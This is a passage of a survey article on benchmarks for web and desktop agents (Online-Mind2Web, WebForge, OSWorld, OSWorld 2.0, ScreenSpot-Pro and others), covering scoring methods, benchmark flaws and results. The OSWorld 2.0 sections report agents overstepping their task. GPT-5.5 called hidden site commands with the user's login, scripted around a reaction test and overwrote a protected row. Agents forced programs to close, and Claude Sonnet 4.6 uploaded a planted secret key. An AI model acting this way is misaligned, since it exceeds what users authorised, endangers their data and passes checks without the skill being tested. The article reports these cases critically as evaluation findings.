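| OpenAI Operator | 61.3 | 58.3 | 83.7 |

Three of the five newer agents did no better than SeeAct, which dates from early 2024. The table's success rates can also make WebJudge look more accurate than it is. It misjudges about one attempt in seven, but many of these errors cancel out, so its rates are within four points of the human ones on average. The errors therefore matter less for comparing agents than for deciding whether a particular task went well.

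Most of Operator's mistakes were grounding errors. Mistakes with filters and sorting, such as setting the wrong price range or none at all, made up 57.7% of the total. Operator was thorough, taking 2.6 times as many steps as a person on the tasks it completed.

The harness also affects results on live sites, especially cost. In the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4 completed 40.0% of Online-Mind2Web with the Browser Use harness for $1,577, and 36.7% with SeeAct for $246. GPT-5 with SeeAct had the best result, 42.3%.

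### What each kind of site gives up

A tester can return a copied site to its starting state and run a hundred agents on identical tasks. On a live site, two agents tested a month apart may face different pages, prices and stock. Xue and colleagues promise to replace tasks that stop working with new ones of similar difficulty. This keeps the benchmark usable, but scores from different years come from somewhat different tests. They also had to leave out websites with strong protection against bots, so their live benchmark lacks an obstacle that a real user's agent would meet. Results also vary with how testers run the tasks. In *Emergence WebVoyager*, Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026) audited testing on WebVoyager and found ambiguous tasks and inconsistent procedures.

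Actions on live sites also have consequences. A benchmark could place actual orders every time it runs, and Chae, Park and Ritter (2026) list spam and unintended payments among the dangers of letting agents practise on real sites. Results are harder to verify too, because the tester can't look in the company's database and a judge has to infer from screenshots whether a booking exists. Under the definition of a grounded environment used here, live sites clearly meet the first two conditions but often meet the third only indirectly.

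The copies cover only a small number of sites, and they run more reliably than live ones. *WAREX* adds network faults, server errors and unexpected pop-ups to WebArena and two other benchmarks, and reports large drops in success. Parts of a copy can also become unavailable. *Web$hell* (2026) had to drop 23 of the 812 audited WebArena tasks because the Wikipedia data couldn't be downloaded.

Copying more sites by hand would be expensive, so some researchers now have language models build sites. Chae and colleagues use coding agents to clone real websites into resettable versions for training, with checks that read the clone's database. *WebForge* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) generates new websites instead. One agent plans a task, and a second builds a site for it using real product details, images and news text. A third adds pop-up advertisements, cookie notices and network delays. A fourth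 follows the intended solution in a real browser, with at most 50 actions, and rejects the task if the solution doesn't work. Of 1,260 generated tasks, 934 were kept.

Each WebForge site is a set of static pages with no server behind them, so the tester only has to open a file. The browser stores the contents of a shopping cart or a submitted form, which leaves no central database to inspect. Yuan and colleagues instead have the page compute a code from everything the agent has done to the site, and the agent reports that code as its answer. If the site is in the wrong state, the code will be wrong. A language model then compares the reported code with the correct one, which requires very little judgement.

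Gemini 3 Pro did best, completing 75.9% of the tasks overall and 58.0% of the hardest third. Without screenshots, it completed 59.2%. On average, the models completed 48.3% of tasks such as filling a cart and checking out, which were among the hardest.

WebForge makes noisy sites reproducible, but it is less certain how realistic they are. The main experiments don't compare the same sites with and without the noise, so they can't show how much the pop-ups matter. A site that a language model designed may also be unusually easy for language models to read. The final filter removes any task that the checking agent couldn't complete even when given the solution.

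### Longer tasks

Most of these tasks take a person no more than a few minutes, and many stay on one website. *Odysseys* (2026) has 200 longer tasks drawn from people's real browsing sessions, such as comparing products across shops or planning a trip through several services. Agents attempt them on the live internet, which makes the benchmark more realistic but exposes it to the problems of changing pages.

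A binary score is also less informative for long tasks. Each task in *Odysseys* has an average of 6.1 separately graded requirements. An agent that met each of six requirements 90% of the time, independently, would complete only 53% of tasks in full, and a binary score would count its near misses the same as attempts that met no requirements. The benchmark therefore gives partial credit. It also measures efficiency separately, since an agent may browse for hours.

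*The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) extends the work from browsing to tasks where the agent must also organise what it found and present it, for instance as slides. Even Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 had low success rates. The best agent was Perplexity's Comet, a commercial AI browser, running Claude Opus 4.7. The same model did much worse in an open-source harness. Commercial browsers did clearly better on complicated live pages with pop-up advertisements.

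## OSWorld and OSWorld 2.0: tasks on a real desktop

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives agents a whole computer, whereas WebArena limits them to a browser. Agents can therefore be asked to rename a file, retouch a photo or copy figures from an email into a spreadsheet. The benchmark has 369 tasks on Ubuntu, a version of the Linux operating system. The tasks use common programs such as the Chrome browser, the LibreOffice office suite, the Thunderbird mail program and the GIMP image editor, and 101 tasks involve more than one program. Agents can use a terminal or the graphical user interface (GUI), the windows, buttons and menus that people operate by mouse and keyboard.

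### From a starting state to a checked file

The computer is a virtual machine, a complete computer simulated by software on the tester's machine. An agent that deletes the wrong folder damages nothing outside the virtual machine, and the tester can undo the deletion by restoring a snapshot, a saved copy of the virtual machine's entire state.

Each task has a configuration file that controls setup and scoring. The software starts the machine, downloads the files the task needs, and runs commands that open programs or resize windows. Many tasks begin partway through a job, for example with a presentation already open, because that is often when people want help. The 369 tasks have 302 different starting states.

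The agent sees a screenshot, an accessibility tree or both. It replies with Python code that uses pyautogui, a library for controlling the mouse and keyboard. For example, `pyautogui.click(300, 540)` clicks 300 pixels from the left edge of the screen and 540 from the top. The agent can put such commands in a loop. It can also output WAIT, DONE or FAIL. FAIL declares the task impossible and is the right answer for 30 tasks, which ask for features that a program has dropped or never had.

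When the agent finishes or runs out of steps (15 in the original tests), the software does any needed cleanup, such as saving an open file. A getter function then collects evidence from the machine, and an evaluator function compares it with what the task requires. If the task is to delete Amazon's cookies, the getter fetches the browser's cookie data and the evaluator checks for any that belong to Amazon. The benchmark has 134 evaluator functions. Writing and testing the evaluation took about two hours per task.

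### Filling blank cells by mouse or by script

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, discusses a short OSWorld task in its audit of the benchmark. The agent starts with a spreadsheet open in LibreOffice Calc and must fill every blank cell between B1 and E30 with the value from the cell above.

A person might copy each value and paste it into the blank cells beneath. An agent doing the same has to find the cells on the screen, and a click slightly too low lands in the wrong row. It also has to work from top to bottom, because a blank cell below another blank takes the value just pasted into the one above.

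The agent could instead open a terminal and edit the file with a short Python script that uses openpyxl, a package for editing spreadsheets. This avoids the clicking, but the agent still has to find the right file and the right range. The script's changes could also be lost, because Calc still has the old version open and saving that window later could overwrite them.

The check covers only the finished spreadsheet, so an agent can pass using either method. A pass therefore doesn't show whether the agent can operate a spreadsheet program through its graphical interface.

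### The first results

Xie and colleagues had computer science students who were new to the software attempt every task. They completed 72.36%, with a median time of 112 seconds. The best model, GPT-4, completed 12.24% using the accessibility tree without screenshots. The best score from screenshots alone was 5.80%.

The tree gives each element's position in numbers, so a model can copy coordinates instead of estimating them from an image. Drawing numbered boxes around the elements also raised the score of GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, from 5.26% to 11.77%, because it could name a box rather than a point. However, the boxes clutter a spreadsheet because it has so many cells, and some tasks need a precise point inside an element. Later benchmarks, such as OSWorld-G, test this clicking skill separately.

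No agent completed more than 8% of the tasks that involved several programs. The students did about as well on those tasks (73%) as on the others.

### What OSWorld-Verified repaired

OSWorld's developers spent over 400 hours on four rounds of checks before releasing it, but users still reported about 300 problems in the next 15 months. XLANG Lab, the University of Hong Kong group behind the benchmark, had about ten people work on repairs for two months, according to its *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025).

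Many of the problems came from live websites. Speedtest.net removed a button for exporting results that one task relied on. Other sites blocked agents as robots or required them to prove they were human. The team moved some tasks to similar sites and sent some traffic through proxies. It also rewrote checks that depended on a page's layout to use the page's address instead.

Some tasks could go wrong during setup. In one, the agent has to paste a screenshot at the cursor's position in a document. The setup script presses the down key eight times to put the cursor on the ninth line, which works only if LibreOffice Writer has finished loading. If it hasn't, an agent could follow the instruction exactly and still fail. The benchmark's software now waits for a file to open before it continues.

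Other checks rejected correct work. One task was to double-space the first two paragraphs of a document, and agents could reasonably change the empty line between them or leave it alone. The developers had also marked a task about VS Code's background as impossible because they hadn't thought of the extensions that make it possible.

XLANG Lab mostly changed the checks and left the instructions alone, to keep new scores comparable with old ones. But repairing a check can change a score as much as rewriting an instruction. Suppose a tenth of the tasks are broken so that no agent can pass them, and an agent passes 70% of the rest, for a score of 63%. After the repair, the same agent would score about 70%, which would look like progress even though the agent had not improved. Changes to websites can lower scores by making a task harder.

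Testers had also been changing tasks on their own, sometimes in ways that raised their scores, so even two scores from the same month might come from different versions of the tasks. XLANG Lab now offers to run agents on a common platform.

### Epoch AI's audit

Epoch AI examined the benchmark after these repairs. One reviewer classified all 361 tasks in common use, a total that leaves out eight requiring Google Drive, and another reviewed a random sample. They estimated that:

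- about 15% of tasks need only a terminal;
- a further 30% are meant for the GUI, but scripts can replace much of the GUI use;
- about 10% have errors serious enough to make them invalid;
- about 10% depend on live data from the web.

One invalid task has a stored answer of 24.93, but the reviewers calculated 25.27. Other checks are too strict or too lax. A car rental task gives only dates, but the check requires a time of noon. In another task, the user asks the agent to zoom out a little on a spreadsheet displayed at 260%, and the check accepts any lower zoom level, even an unreadable 10%.

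Many instructions are also ambiguous. One is to align a text box to the right, which could mean moving the box or the text inside it. The reviewers disagreed about whether such instructions were a fair test, but found that guessing the intended meaning was often by far the hardest part of a task. Most tasks are otherwise simple. The median task needs about six clicks, text entries or key presses, and only 12% need more than 20.

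More than a tenth of the instructions had changed again since the 2025 repair. Such continual revision is unusual for an AI benchmark, although an error rate of 10% is ordinary.

Almost half the benchmark requires little or no use of the GUI, so a higher score may reflect better programming rather than better grounding. On the official leaderboard, agents with tools for running code did considerably better than agents limited to the GUI. But agents limited to the GUI can still run code, because they can open a terminal by clicking and typing. Some models whose harness gave them no code tools still downloaded packages such as openpyxl.

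*OSWorld-MCP* (2025) adds tools that the agent can call directly through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to other software. The benchmark measures whether the agent chooses well between these tools and the GUI, and whether it picks the right tool.

### From 12% to 85%

By July 2025 the best score on the repaired tasks was 60.76%, from the agent CoACT-1. OpenAI's o3 completed between 9.1% and 23.0% of the tasks in a basic harness, depending on the number of steps allowed, but 56.0% in Agent S2.5, a more elaborate harness.

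R&D World (2026), a trade publication, collected later scores from developers' own documents. As of June 2026, GPT-5.5 had scored 78.7%, Claude Opus 4.8 83.4% and Claude Mythos Preview 85.4%.

Agents have passed the students' 72%, but the students attempted the tasks before the repairs and didn't know the programs. If a tenth of the tasks still have serious errors, 85% is close to the highest score an agent could honestly earn. The rise from 12% is far too large for repairs to explain, and Epoch AI accepts that much of it reflects better computer use. A difference of two or three points between recent models is weak evidence that one is better than another.

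### Longer work on 31 self-hosted sites

*OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) replaced OSWorld's short tasks with 108 workflows. The median workflow takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, compared with two minutes for the original tasks. Trained annotators devised about 90% of the workflows after learning the software from tutorials and by trying it. The programs include video editors, music notation software and tools for designing mechanical parts.

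Live websites had caused much of the first version's trouble, so the developers built or installed 31 replacement sites, including an email service, a bank and a team chat. Most have invented names, such as MailHub for Gmail, partly so that an agent doesn't go to the real site. Before an attempt, the software loads a prepared state into each site the task uses. Afterwards, the checking program reads the final state and any files the agent uploaded. Agents can still search the open web.

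Tasks have an average of 27 checkpoints each, with different weights. The program checks them all against the final state, in no fixed order, so an agent can earn credit for a later part of the job despite a mistake in an earlier one. A language model judges checkpoints that are hard to check with code, such as whether an email suits its context. Its judgments make up 11.5% of the total score and at most half of the score for any one task.

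OSWorld's original rules barred agents from asking questions. In OSWorld 2.0, a user simulator answers the agent's questions, using only the facts that the task gives it. In one task, the agent has to complete a visa application for a student whose programme costs $18,000 but whose bank certificate shows only $12,000. A good agent stops and asks for better evidence.

Eight safety checks test for side effects, such as damaged documents, a full disk or exposed passwords. Their results are separate from the task score, and the two can differ. Claude Sonnet 4.6 earned full marks for finishing a machine learning project and uploading it to GitLab, but one of the uploaded files contained a secret key that the testers had planted and the model had seen while working.

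### A reimbursement claim in 493 steps

In one OSWorld 2.0 task, a user wants to claim expenses for a conference and a talk at Stanford. The agent starts with the university's travel guidelines open in LibreOffice and the email, bank and expenses sites open in the browser. It has to find out for itself what the claim needs.

The guidelines give an account code for each kind of expense. The receipts are in the email inbox. A receipt for four nights in Menlo Park lists $1,846.00 for the room, $260.61 for service and $247.38 for taxes before the total of $2,353.99. The total is the only correct amount for the claim. The bank account confirms what the user paid. The form also has fields for an employee number and a cost centre, which are in a claim the user submitted earlier but not in the instruction or the emails.

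*OSWorld 2.0* describes one attempt in detail. The agent read the guidelines by step 9 and opened the earlier claim at step 139. At step 274 it ran a Python script to assemble three supporting documents. It submitted the claim at step 492, with five expense lines and the documents attached, and scored 0.76. The location for a daily allowance was wrong, and some images were missing from the attachments.

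Binary scoring counts this attempt as a failure, and an accounts office might well send such a claim back. But a score of zero would hide that the agent filled in and submitted a form that drew on five applications. The reported faults were wrong details entered in the correct form, which come from losing track of the task rather than from misplaced clicks.

### When the screen changes before the click

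OSWorld 2.0 has ten tasks in which new information arrives during the work. In one, an accountant's agent fills in purchase orders according to a manager's rules in the team chat. While it works, the manager grants an exception for a camera, then raises the limit for hardware from $1,000 to $2,000 and changes the approved supplier. An agent that read the rules only at the start would produce a form that follows the old rules.

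In six tasks, the content on the screen keeps moving. To book a hotel on the TravelHub site, the agent must first close an advertisement that drifts around the page. It takes a screenshot, locates the close button, and clicks, but by then the button has moved. If the advertisement moves at *v* pixels per second and the agent takes *d* seconds between the screenshot and the click, the click misses by *v* × *d* pixels. At 50 pixels per second, a six-second delay makes the click miss by 300 pixels. More careful reasoning takes longer and so increases the error.

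The agent's click was correct for the screen it saw, so the failure lies in the cycle of looking, thinking and acting. In a talk described in Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), project co-lead Mengqi Yuan compares this cycle to a person who closes their eyes to think and then opens them to act. An agent that watched the screen continuously could correct its aim, as people do.

### Seats that are adjacent only on the screen

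Yuan's talk also described a task in which the agent has to buy two concert tickets for adjacent seats. Two available seats look adjacent on the seating chart. The page's code also lists both as available, but their seat numbers aren't consecutive, so the agent has to decide whether to rely on the chart or the code.

An agent that used only screenshots or only the code wouldn't notice the conflict. The screenshots and the code are both observations, and either can misrepresent where the seats are. An agent that uses scripts therefore still needs grounding, but it has to know what an entry in the code refers to instead of finding something on the screen.

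The models tend to use different strategies. *OSWorld 2.0* classifies each attempt by its main strategy, using labels that GPT-5.5 assigned and people verified. GPT-5.5 worked mainly through code, files or direct calls to programs in 77 of the 108 tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 15. In the purchase order task, GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file and overwrote a protected row. Claude Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet intact but missed one of the approvals.

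Scripts can also let an agent pass a task without using the skill it was meant to test. GPT-5.5 got past the drifting advertisement by searching the site's code for hidden commands, calling them with the user's login and opening the checkout page directly. In a browser game meant to test reactions, it wrote a script that read the pixels and pressed the keys. Both attempts passed, so GPT-5.5's completion of three of the six moving-screen tasks is poor evidence that it can act on a moving screen.

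The hotel user had asked the assistant only to select a room, and might not expect it to use the site's hidden commands. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 bypassed the visible interface in about a third of 216 attempts, for example by changing system settings or forcing programs to close. Checking the final state does not detect such behaviour unless somebody has written a specific test for it.

### Scores at launch

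In the launch tests, all models worked from screenshots and could take up to 500 steps. The Claude models used Anthropic's computer-use tool, and the others wrote pyautogui code. Some could take several actions per step.

| Model | Actions per step | Binary score (%) | Partial score (%) | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Several | 20.6 | 54.8 | $72 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Several | 18.2 | 48.9 | $34 |
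| GPT-5.5 | Several | 13.0 | 49.5 | $26 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | One | 18.5 | 49.3 | $76 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | One | 13.9 | 49.1 | $36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | One | 8.3 | 41.5 | $22 |
| MiniMax M3 | One | 4.6 | 22.3 | $2 |
| Kimi 2.6 | One | 4.6 | 22.1 | $7 |
| Qwen 3.7-Plus | One | 2.8 | 21.5 | $4 |

Partial and binary scores can give different rankings. GPT-5.5 matched Claude Opus 4.7 on partial credit but finished fewer tasks. According to Steel.dev, Claude Sonnet 4.6's partial score rose from 33.9% with medium reasoning to 41.5% with maximum reasoning, but its binary score fell from 9.3% to 8.3%, a difference of one task. With only 108 tasks, a binary score near 20% has a standard error of almost four points, so the order of the top few models is uncertain.

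Completion rates fell sharply as tasks got longer. GPT-5.5 finished 24% of the tasks that take people less than 45 minutes. None of the four models in that analysis, including GPT-5.5, finished any of the 17 longest tasks, which take people over two and a half hours.

The main problem was final states that were plausible but wrong in some required detail, which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 each produced in over 90 attempts. Failures to read or use the screen properly were also common, appearing in 22 of GPT-5.5's 108 attempts and 50 of Claude Opus 4.7's. The agents tended to stop before checking their work, and they spent less than 7% of their effort on recovering from mistakes.

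### Scores since launch

Binary scores roughly doubled within three months. AnotherWrapper's *OSWorld 2.0 (Strict)* (2026), a leaderboard that collects published results, lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 41.7% on September 1. Snorkel AI's account of the talk, two days later, gives it a binary score above 45% and a partial score above 60%. The lower binary figure looks more reliable because it matches 45 of 108 tasks, and the talk may have reported that count as a percentage. The model also scored zero on some tasks because Anthropic's safeguards intervened, so its result may understate its ability.

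OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, at about 40 minutes per task, and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, at about 75 minutes. TechRadar gives 70.2% for Claude Opus 5 in the same comparison. Powerdrill AI, a software company, labels GPT-6 Astra's result as a partial score on the benchmark's offline set, so the closest launch figure is Claude Opus 4.8's partial score of 54.8% rather than 20.6%. Even that comparison is inexact, because the 54.8% covers all 108 tasks. We also can't tell from a partial score how many tasks GPT-6 Astra finished.

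Step limits can matter as much as the choice of model. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) lists partial scores for attempts limited to 150 steps. Claude Opus 4.7, which took one action at a time, got 20.3%, less than half its score with 500 steps. GPT-5.5, which takes several actions per step, got 46.7%, almost the same as its score with 500 steps.

The first version's tasks changed over time, so the developers now publish fixed releases. Each specifies the tasks, websites, software and machine image, and corrections go into a new release. Scores are comparable only within one release, and even then the harness can differ. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) uses the same June release as the launch tests but gives its agent shell commands as well as the GUI. It also uses one model, Qwen 3.7-Plus, as the agent, the simulated user and the judge, so a small part of the score depends on the model's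 judgment of its own output.

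## ScreenSpot-Pro and OSWorld-G: finding the right place to click

An agent that fails an OSWorld task may have misunderstood the request, made a bad plan or missed a button by ten pixels, and the task score doesn't separate these causes. Visual grounding benchmarks test only whether a model can find the right place to click. The model gets one screenshot and one instruction, such as "delete file or folder", and returns a position on the screen. The screenshot never changes, so these tests don't meet the first condition for a grounded environment, but they take few resources to run and a failure has fewer possible causes.

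### Scoring a click

An annotator draws a box around the element that the instruction describes. A prediction is correct if its point falls inside the box. For N test items, with ŷᵢ the predicted point and Bᵢ the box,

accuracy = (1/N) × Σ 1[ŷᵢ ∈ Bᵢ]

where the bracketed term is 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss.

Counting any click inside an element's box as correct suits a button, which does the same thing wherever the user clicks it, but it doesn't suit many other actions. To select a phrase, a person presses the mouse button before the first letter and releases it after the last, so a correct answer needs two points. On a volume slider, any click on the control would count as correct, but only one place on the track sets the volume to 30%.

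*DragOn* (Bout, Langevin and Riochet, 2026) counted how often agents need to drag. It found that 50 of 361 OSWorld tasks (13.9%) need at least one drag, mostly to select spreadsheet cells, highlight text or resize something. On AndroidWorld, a phone benchmark, 96 of 116 tasks need one, because opening an app usually takes a swipe.

### Numbers, coordinates and regions

SeeAct, the early 2024 web agent, does not use coordinates. According to *Navigating the Digital World as Humans Do* (Gou, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the model first writes its plan in words, such as typing "4k monitor" into the search bar at the top of the page, and then picks the search bar from a short list of elements. The list comes from the page's code or from set-of-mark prompting, which draws numbered boxes on the screenshot and roughly doubled GPT-4V's score on OSWorld.

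A general model can do this without training in coordinates, but the software needs a reliable list of elements. Gou and colleagues cite a survey of the top million websites that found accessibility errors, such as missing labels, on 95.9% of home pages. A page's code can take up to ten times as many tokens as its screenshot. Some targets, such as the gap between two letters, aren't on any list.

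Gou and colleagues therefore kept SeeAct's written plan but replaced the list with a separate model, UGround. It takes the screenshot and a description of the element, and outputs the element's coordinates as ordinary text, such as "(556, 26)".

Training UGround required a huge number of elements with known positions. Web pages supply these automatically because their code specifies where each element appears. The researchers then generated descriptions of the elements based on their appearance, position or function. One heart-shaped button might be the "hollow heart button", the "button below the Pokémon shirt" or the way to "favor the Pokémon shirt". The full dataset covers 10 million elements in 1.3 million screenshots, all from web pages and Android phones.

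UGround scored 73.3% on ScreenSpot, an earlier benchmark with 1,272 instructions. SeeClick, a previous specialist model, scored 53.4%, and GPT-4o scored 18.3%. UGround also found 82.5% of the text targets on desktop screens, although its grounding data included no desktop programs.

In *Scaling Computer-Use Grounding via User Interface Decomposition and Synthesis*, Xie, Deng and colleagues (2025) also had their models write coordinates, but they thought models would learn too little about fine control from web pages. Their dataset, Jedi, contains 4 million synthetic examples. They extracted icons from program files and exported whole-screen designs from Figma, a design tool. They also had language models write working components, such as a slider for an air conditioner, and recorded where the software drew each part.

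A 7-billion-parameter model trained on Jedi scored 91.7% on ScreenSpot-v2, a later version of ScreenSpot. GPT-4o alone completed 5.0% of the full tasks in OSWorld. When GPT-4o wrote an instruction for each step and the Jedi model chose where to act, the pair completed 22.7% within 15 steps and 27.0% within 100.

Writing coordinates as text has an awkward consequence for training. If the recorded click is at (556, 26), the model incurs a penalty for writing (560, 26), even though both points are inside the search bar. Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *GUI-Actor*, removed the coordinates. Vision models already divide an image into small patches and represent each as a vector, a list of numbers. GUI-Actor writes a special marker where the coordinates would go, then compares the marker's vector with that of every patch:

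aᵢ = exp(z·zᵢ / √d) / Σⱼ exp(z·zⱼ / √d)

Here z is the vector for the marker, which carries information about the instruction, zᵢ is the vector for patch i, and d is the length of the vectors. The weights aᵢ add up to 1 and form a heat map of the screen. In training, the ideal heat map spreads its weight evenly over every patch that touches the target's box, so the model isn't penalised for spreading weight across the whole button instead of concentrating it on the exact centre.

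A heat map can have several peaks, so a second, smaller model can check up to 20 candidate positions, starting with the one with the highest weight. For each candidate, it receives the screenshot with a red circle at that position and estimates the probability that the circle marks the right place. The agent clicks on the first candidate whose probability passes a threshold.

GUI-Actor was trained on about a million screenshots. Without the checking model, its 7-billion-parameter version scored 44.6% on ScreenSpot-Pro, while UI-TARS, a model ten times as large, scored 38.1%. Some of that lead came from a newer base model, since GUI-Actor scored 40.7% with an older one. Jedi used the same newer base and scored 39.5%, but it was trained on different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of heat maps. *Seg2Click* (2026) predicts which individual pixels belong to the target. With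 the same 3-billion-parameter base, it scored 47.0% and GUI-Actor scored 42.2%.

### Experts' screens and agents' screens

By 2025 the best models were scoring about 90% on ScreenSpot-v2. In *ScreenSpot-Pro*, Li, Meng and colleagues (2025) objected that the original ScreenSpot used small cropped areas of the screen and neglected professional software. They recruited people with at least five years' experience of programs such as Photoshop, AutoCAD and MATLAB, and asked them to do their normal work where possible. The experts pressed a shortcut key to take a screenshot, then marked a target and wrote an instruction for it. At least two annotators reviewed each item.

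ScreenSpot-Pro has 1,581 items from 23 applications and three operating systems. Its average target covers 0.07% of the screen, compared with 2.01% in ScreenSpot. On a 2560-by-1440 screen, a square covering 0.07% would be about 51 pixels wide. The best model in the original tests, OS-Atlas-7B, scored 18.9%.

Xie and colleagues considered those very large screens rare in ordinary computing, so they built OSWorld-G at the common sizes of 720p and 1080p, using screenshots from agents' attempts at OSWorld tasks. Annotators who knew the software spent about half an hour on each of the 564 items and tested the difficult cases in the real program. Some items require unusual precision, such as placing the cursor between the word "person" and the number "1".

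Every item also has a second wording that assumes no knowledge of software. For example, "Open the filter function for search settings" is reworded as an instruction to click the button with a funnel icon to the right of the search settings bar. Models generally did better with the second wording, so some errors that look like poor aim come from not knowing what an icon means.

In 54 of OSWorld-G's items, the target doesn't exist. For example, the instruction may be to open Firefox when the screen has no Firefox icon. The model should refuse, but most of the 2025 models never did. The larger Jedi model refused in only 7.4% of these cases, even though its developers had created over 2.6 million training examples of this kind by pairing instructions with unrelated screenshots. A model that always clicks can score at most 90.4% on the benchmark. If an agent used such a model, it would also click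 on something whenever its planner was wrong about what was on the screen.

### Scores in 2026

The table combines older results with results from *GroundAnything* (Yu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) and one published score listed in *MHVF* (2026). All figures are percentages.

| System | Year | ScreenSpot-Pro | OSWorld-G |
|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Atlas-7B | 2024 | 18.9 | 27.7 |
| UGround-V1-7B | 2024 | 31.1 | 36.4 |
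| Jedi-7B | 2025 | 39.5 | 54.1 |
| GUI-Actor-7B | 2025 | 44.6 | – |
| GPT-5.5 with cropping | 2026 | 87.9 | – |
| GroundAnything, 4 billion parameters | 2026 | 76.0 | 81.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | 93.2 | Above 81.2 |

A general commercial model now leads both benchmarks, though in 2024 GPT-4o was far behind small specialist models on ScreenSpot. The specialists are still useful because they are small and can be fast. GroundAnything generates parts of its answer in parallel instead of one token at a time, which matters when a button may move before the click.

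Much of the improvement on ScreenSpot-Pro has come from running models a second time on a smaller part of the screenshot. UGround could accept an image of at most 1,344 by 1,344 pixels, so a small icon on a large screen could be reduced to a few blurred dots. Li and colleagues tested two methods that involved no further training. Cropping the area around OS-Atlas's first guess and running the model again raised its score from 18.9% to 40.2%. Having GPT-4o suggest where to search, using its knowledge of how programs arrange their menus, raised the score to 48.1%.

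Newer models also benefit from zooming in. In *Your VLM Knows What to Inspect* (2026), closer inspection raised Qwen3-VL's ScreenSpot-Pro score from 54.8% to 68.7%, and its score on icons in engineering software from 14.1% to 40.6%. A ScreenSpot-Pro score therefore depends heavily on whether the harness lets the model zoom in. *GUI-Lens* (2026), which crops in stages, reached 96.8% on ScreenSpot-v2 with GPT-5.5, leaving little room for improvement on that benchmark.

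### Covered windows and exact values

Most grounding tests show one tidy window. For *WinDeskGround*, Zhao, Chen and Wang (2026) collected 585 screenshots of real Windows applications and wrote a program that stacks them on a desktop. The program controls the number of windows, how much of the target remains visible, and how many of the other windows contain similar elements. The easiest of the five difficulty levels has two to four windows and a fully visible target, while the hardest has 10 to 15 windows and covers 50–70% of the target.

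The best three of the five models scored over 80% on single windows. One of them, InfiGUI, fell to 61.6% at the second level, 44.9% at the third and 21.4% at the fourth. No model scored above about 11% at the hardest level.

Separate tests of each factor suggest that covering the target reduces accuracy the most. Accuracy stayed between about 70% and 80% for the best models with as many as 12 windows open, but fell below 20% when only 30–50% of the target was visible. Similar elements made little difference, perhaps because the program placed them behind the target's window. In one example, another window partly covered the "Paste" option in a menu. A person could still have recognised the option from the visible parts of its word and icon, but UGround chose a fully visible icon elsewhere.

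The results at the hardest level are less reliable, because human checkers accepted only 79.6% of its target boxes and found more than one valid target in 15.4% of cases. These errors are far too few to explain a fall from 80% to 11%. But all five models tested were open models from 2025 or earlier, and a real agent could move the window out of the way.

*FineState-Bench* (Ji, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can put a control into an exact state, such as a particular date, colour or slider value. Each of the 2,209 items has a box around the whole control and a smaller one around the part the model must operate. The model gives one point to locate the control and another to set it. A prediction succeeds only if the second point falls where it would produce the required state.

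UGround did best, locating the control in 53.0% of cases but reaching the exact state in only 22.8%. The gap was largest for sliders and the seek bars of media players, and much smaller for steppers, the small plus and minus buttons beside a number. The usual score, which counts any click inside the control's box as correct, therefore overstates ability most for continuous controls.

A further experiment added hints to Gemini 2.5 Flash's input. A verbal description of the target barely changed its desktop score, from 0.7% to 0.8%. Also adding a box that the model itself had predicted in an earlier step raised the score to 15.4%. This resembles the benefit of looking twice on ScreenSpot-Pro, and it suggests that part of the weakness comes from asking for the final position in a single step. The test may also understate how well agents perform in actual use, where they can read the slider's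 new value and adjust it.

### Dragging and drawing

*Covering Human Action Space for Computer Use* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), from Microsoft and four universities, introduces CUActSpot, a benchmark of rarer actions. Its 206 items cover ordinary controls, text, tables, shapes on a canvas and natural images. Some need a click, while others need a drag or a drawn outline, such as tracing an object to cut it out of a photo.

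A single box isn't enough to score these actions, so each item has one or more correct regions. If order matters, as when dragging a file into a folder, the predicted points must fall in the regions in sequence. Order doesn't matter for selecting a phrase, which works in either direction. Some items also have banned regions, and a prediction fails if any point lands in one. Without them, a model could improve its chances by scattering points across the screen.

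GPT-5.4 scored 63.6% overall on CUActSpot, with 87.5% on tables but only 43.8% on text and 47.6% on natural images. GUI-Owl, a specialist model with 8 billion parameters, scored 71.1% on ScreenSpot-Pro, compared with 44.5% for GPT-5.4, but only 15.4% on CUActSpot.

Zhang and colleagues suspect that familiarity with particular programs raises scores on ScreenSpot-Pro. An instruction to click Photoshop's dodge tool is hard to follow for anyone who doesn't know its icon, however accurately they can click. To test the effect of training data, they gave their own model extra training on clicking in common applications. Its ScreenSpot-Pro score rose from 26.3% to 41.5%, while its CUActSpot score fell from 44.4% to 36.5%. The extra data may have covered some of the same software as ScreenSpot-Pro, which would support their suspicion.

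DragOn, which tests only drags (highlighting text, selecting cells, resizing elements and moving sliders), is harder. Every frontier model scored below 30% on it. A smaller Qwen model trained on Bout and colleagues' synthetic drags beat them all, so a lack of suitable training data is a plausible cause of their low scores.

However, DragOn's strict scoring rejects some drags that would work. A user can widen a shape by dragging its right edge and releasing the mouse at any height, but DragOn accepts only releases inside a small box at one height. The Qwen model learned this convention from training data built the same way, which may explain some of its lead.

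### Twenty steps in a row

If a task takes n independent steps and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of getting every step right is pⁿ. At 95% accuracy per step, an agent completes a 20-step task 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36% of the time. At 99%, it completes the task 82% of the time. A difference of a few points on a grounding benchmark could therefore determine whether an agent is usable.

At 99% accuracy per step, the same calculation gives a 493-step task a 0.7% chance of success. Yet the agent that filled in the Stanford expenses claim took that many steps and submitted a mostly correct form. The calculation only holds if one mistake ruins the task. But an agent sees a new screenshot after each action, so if it opens the wrong menu, it can close it and try again.

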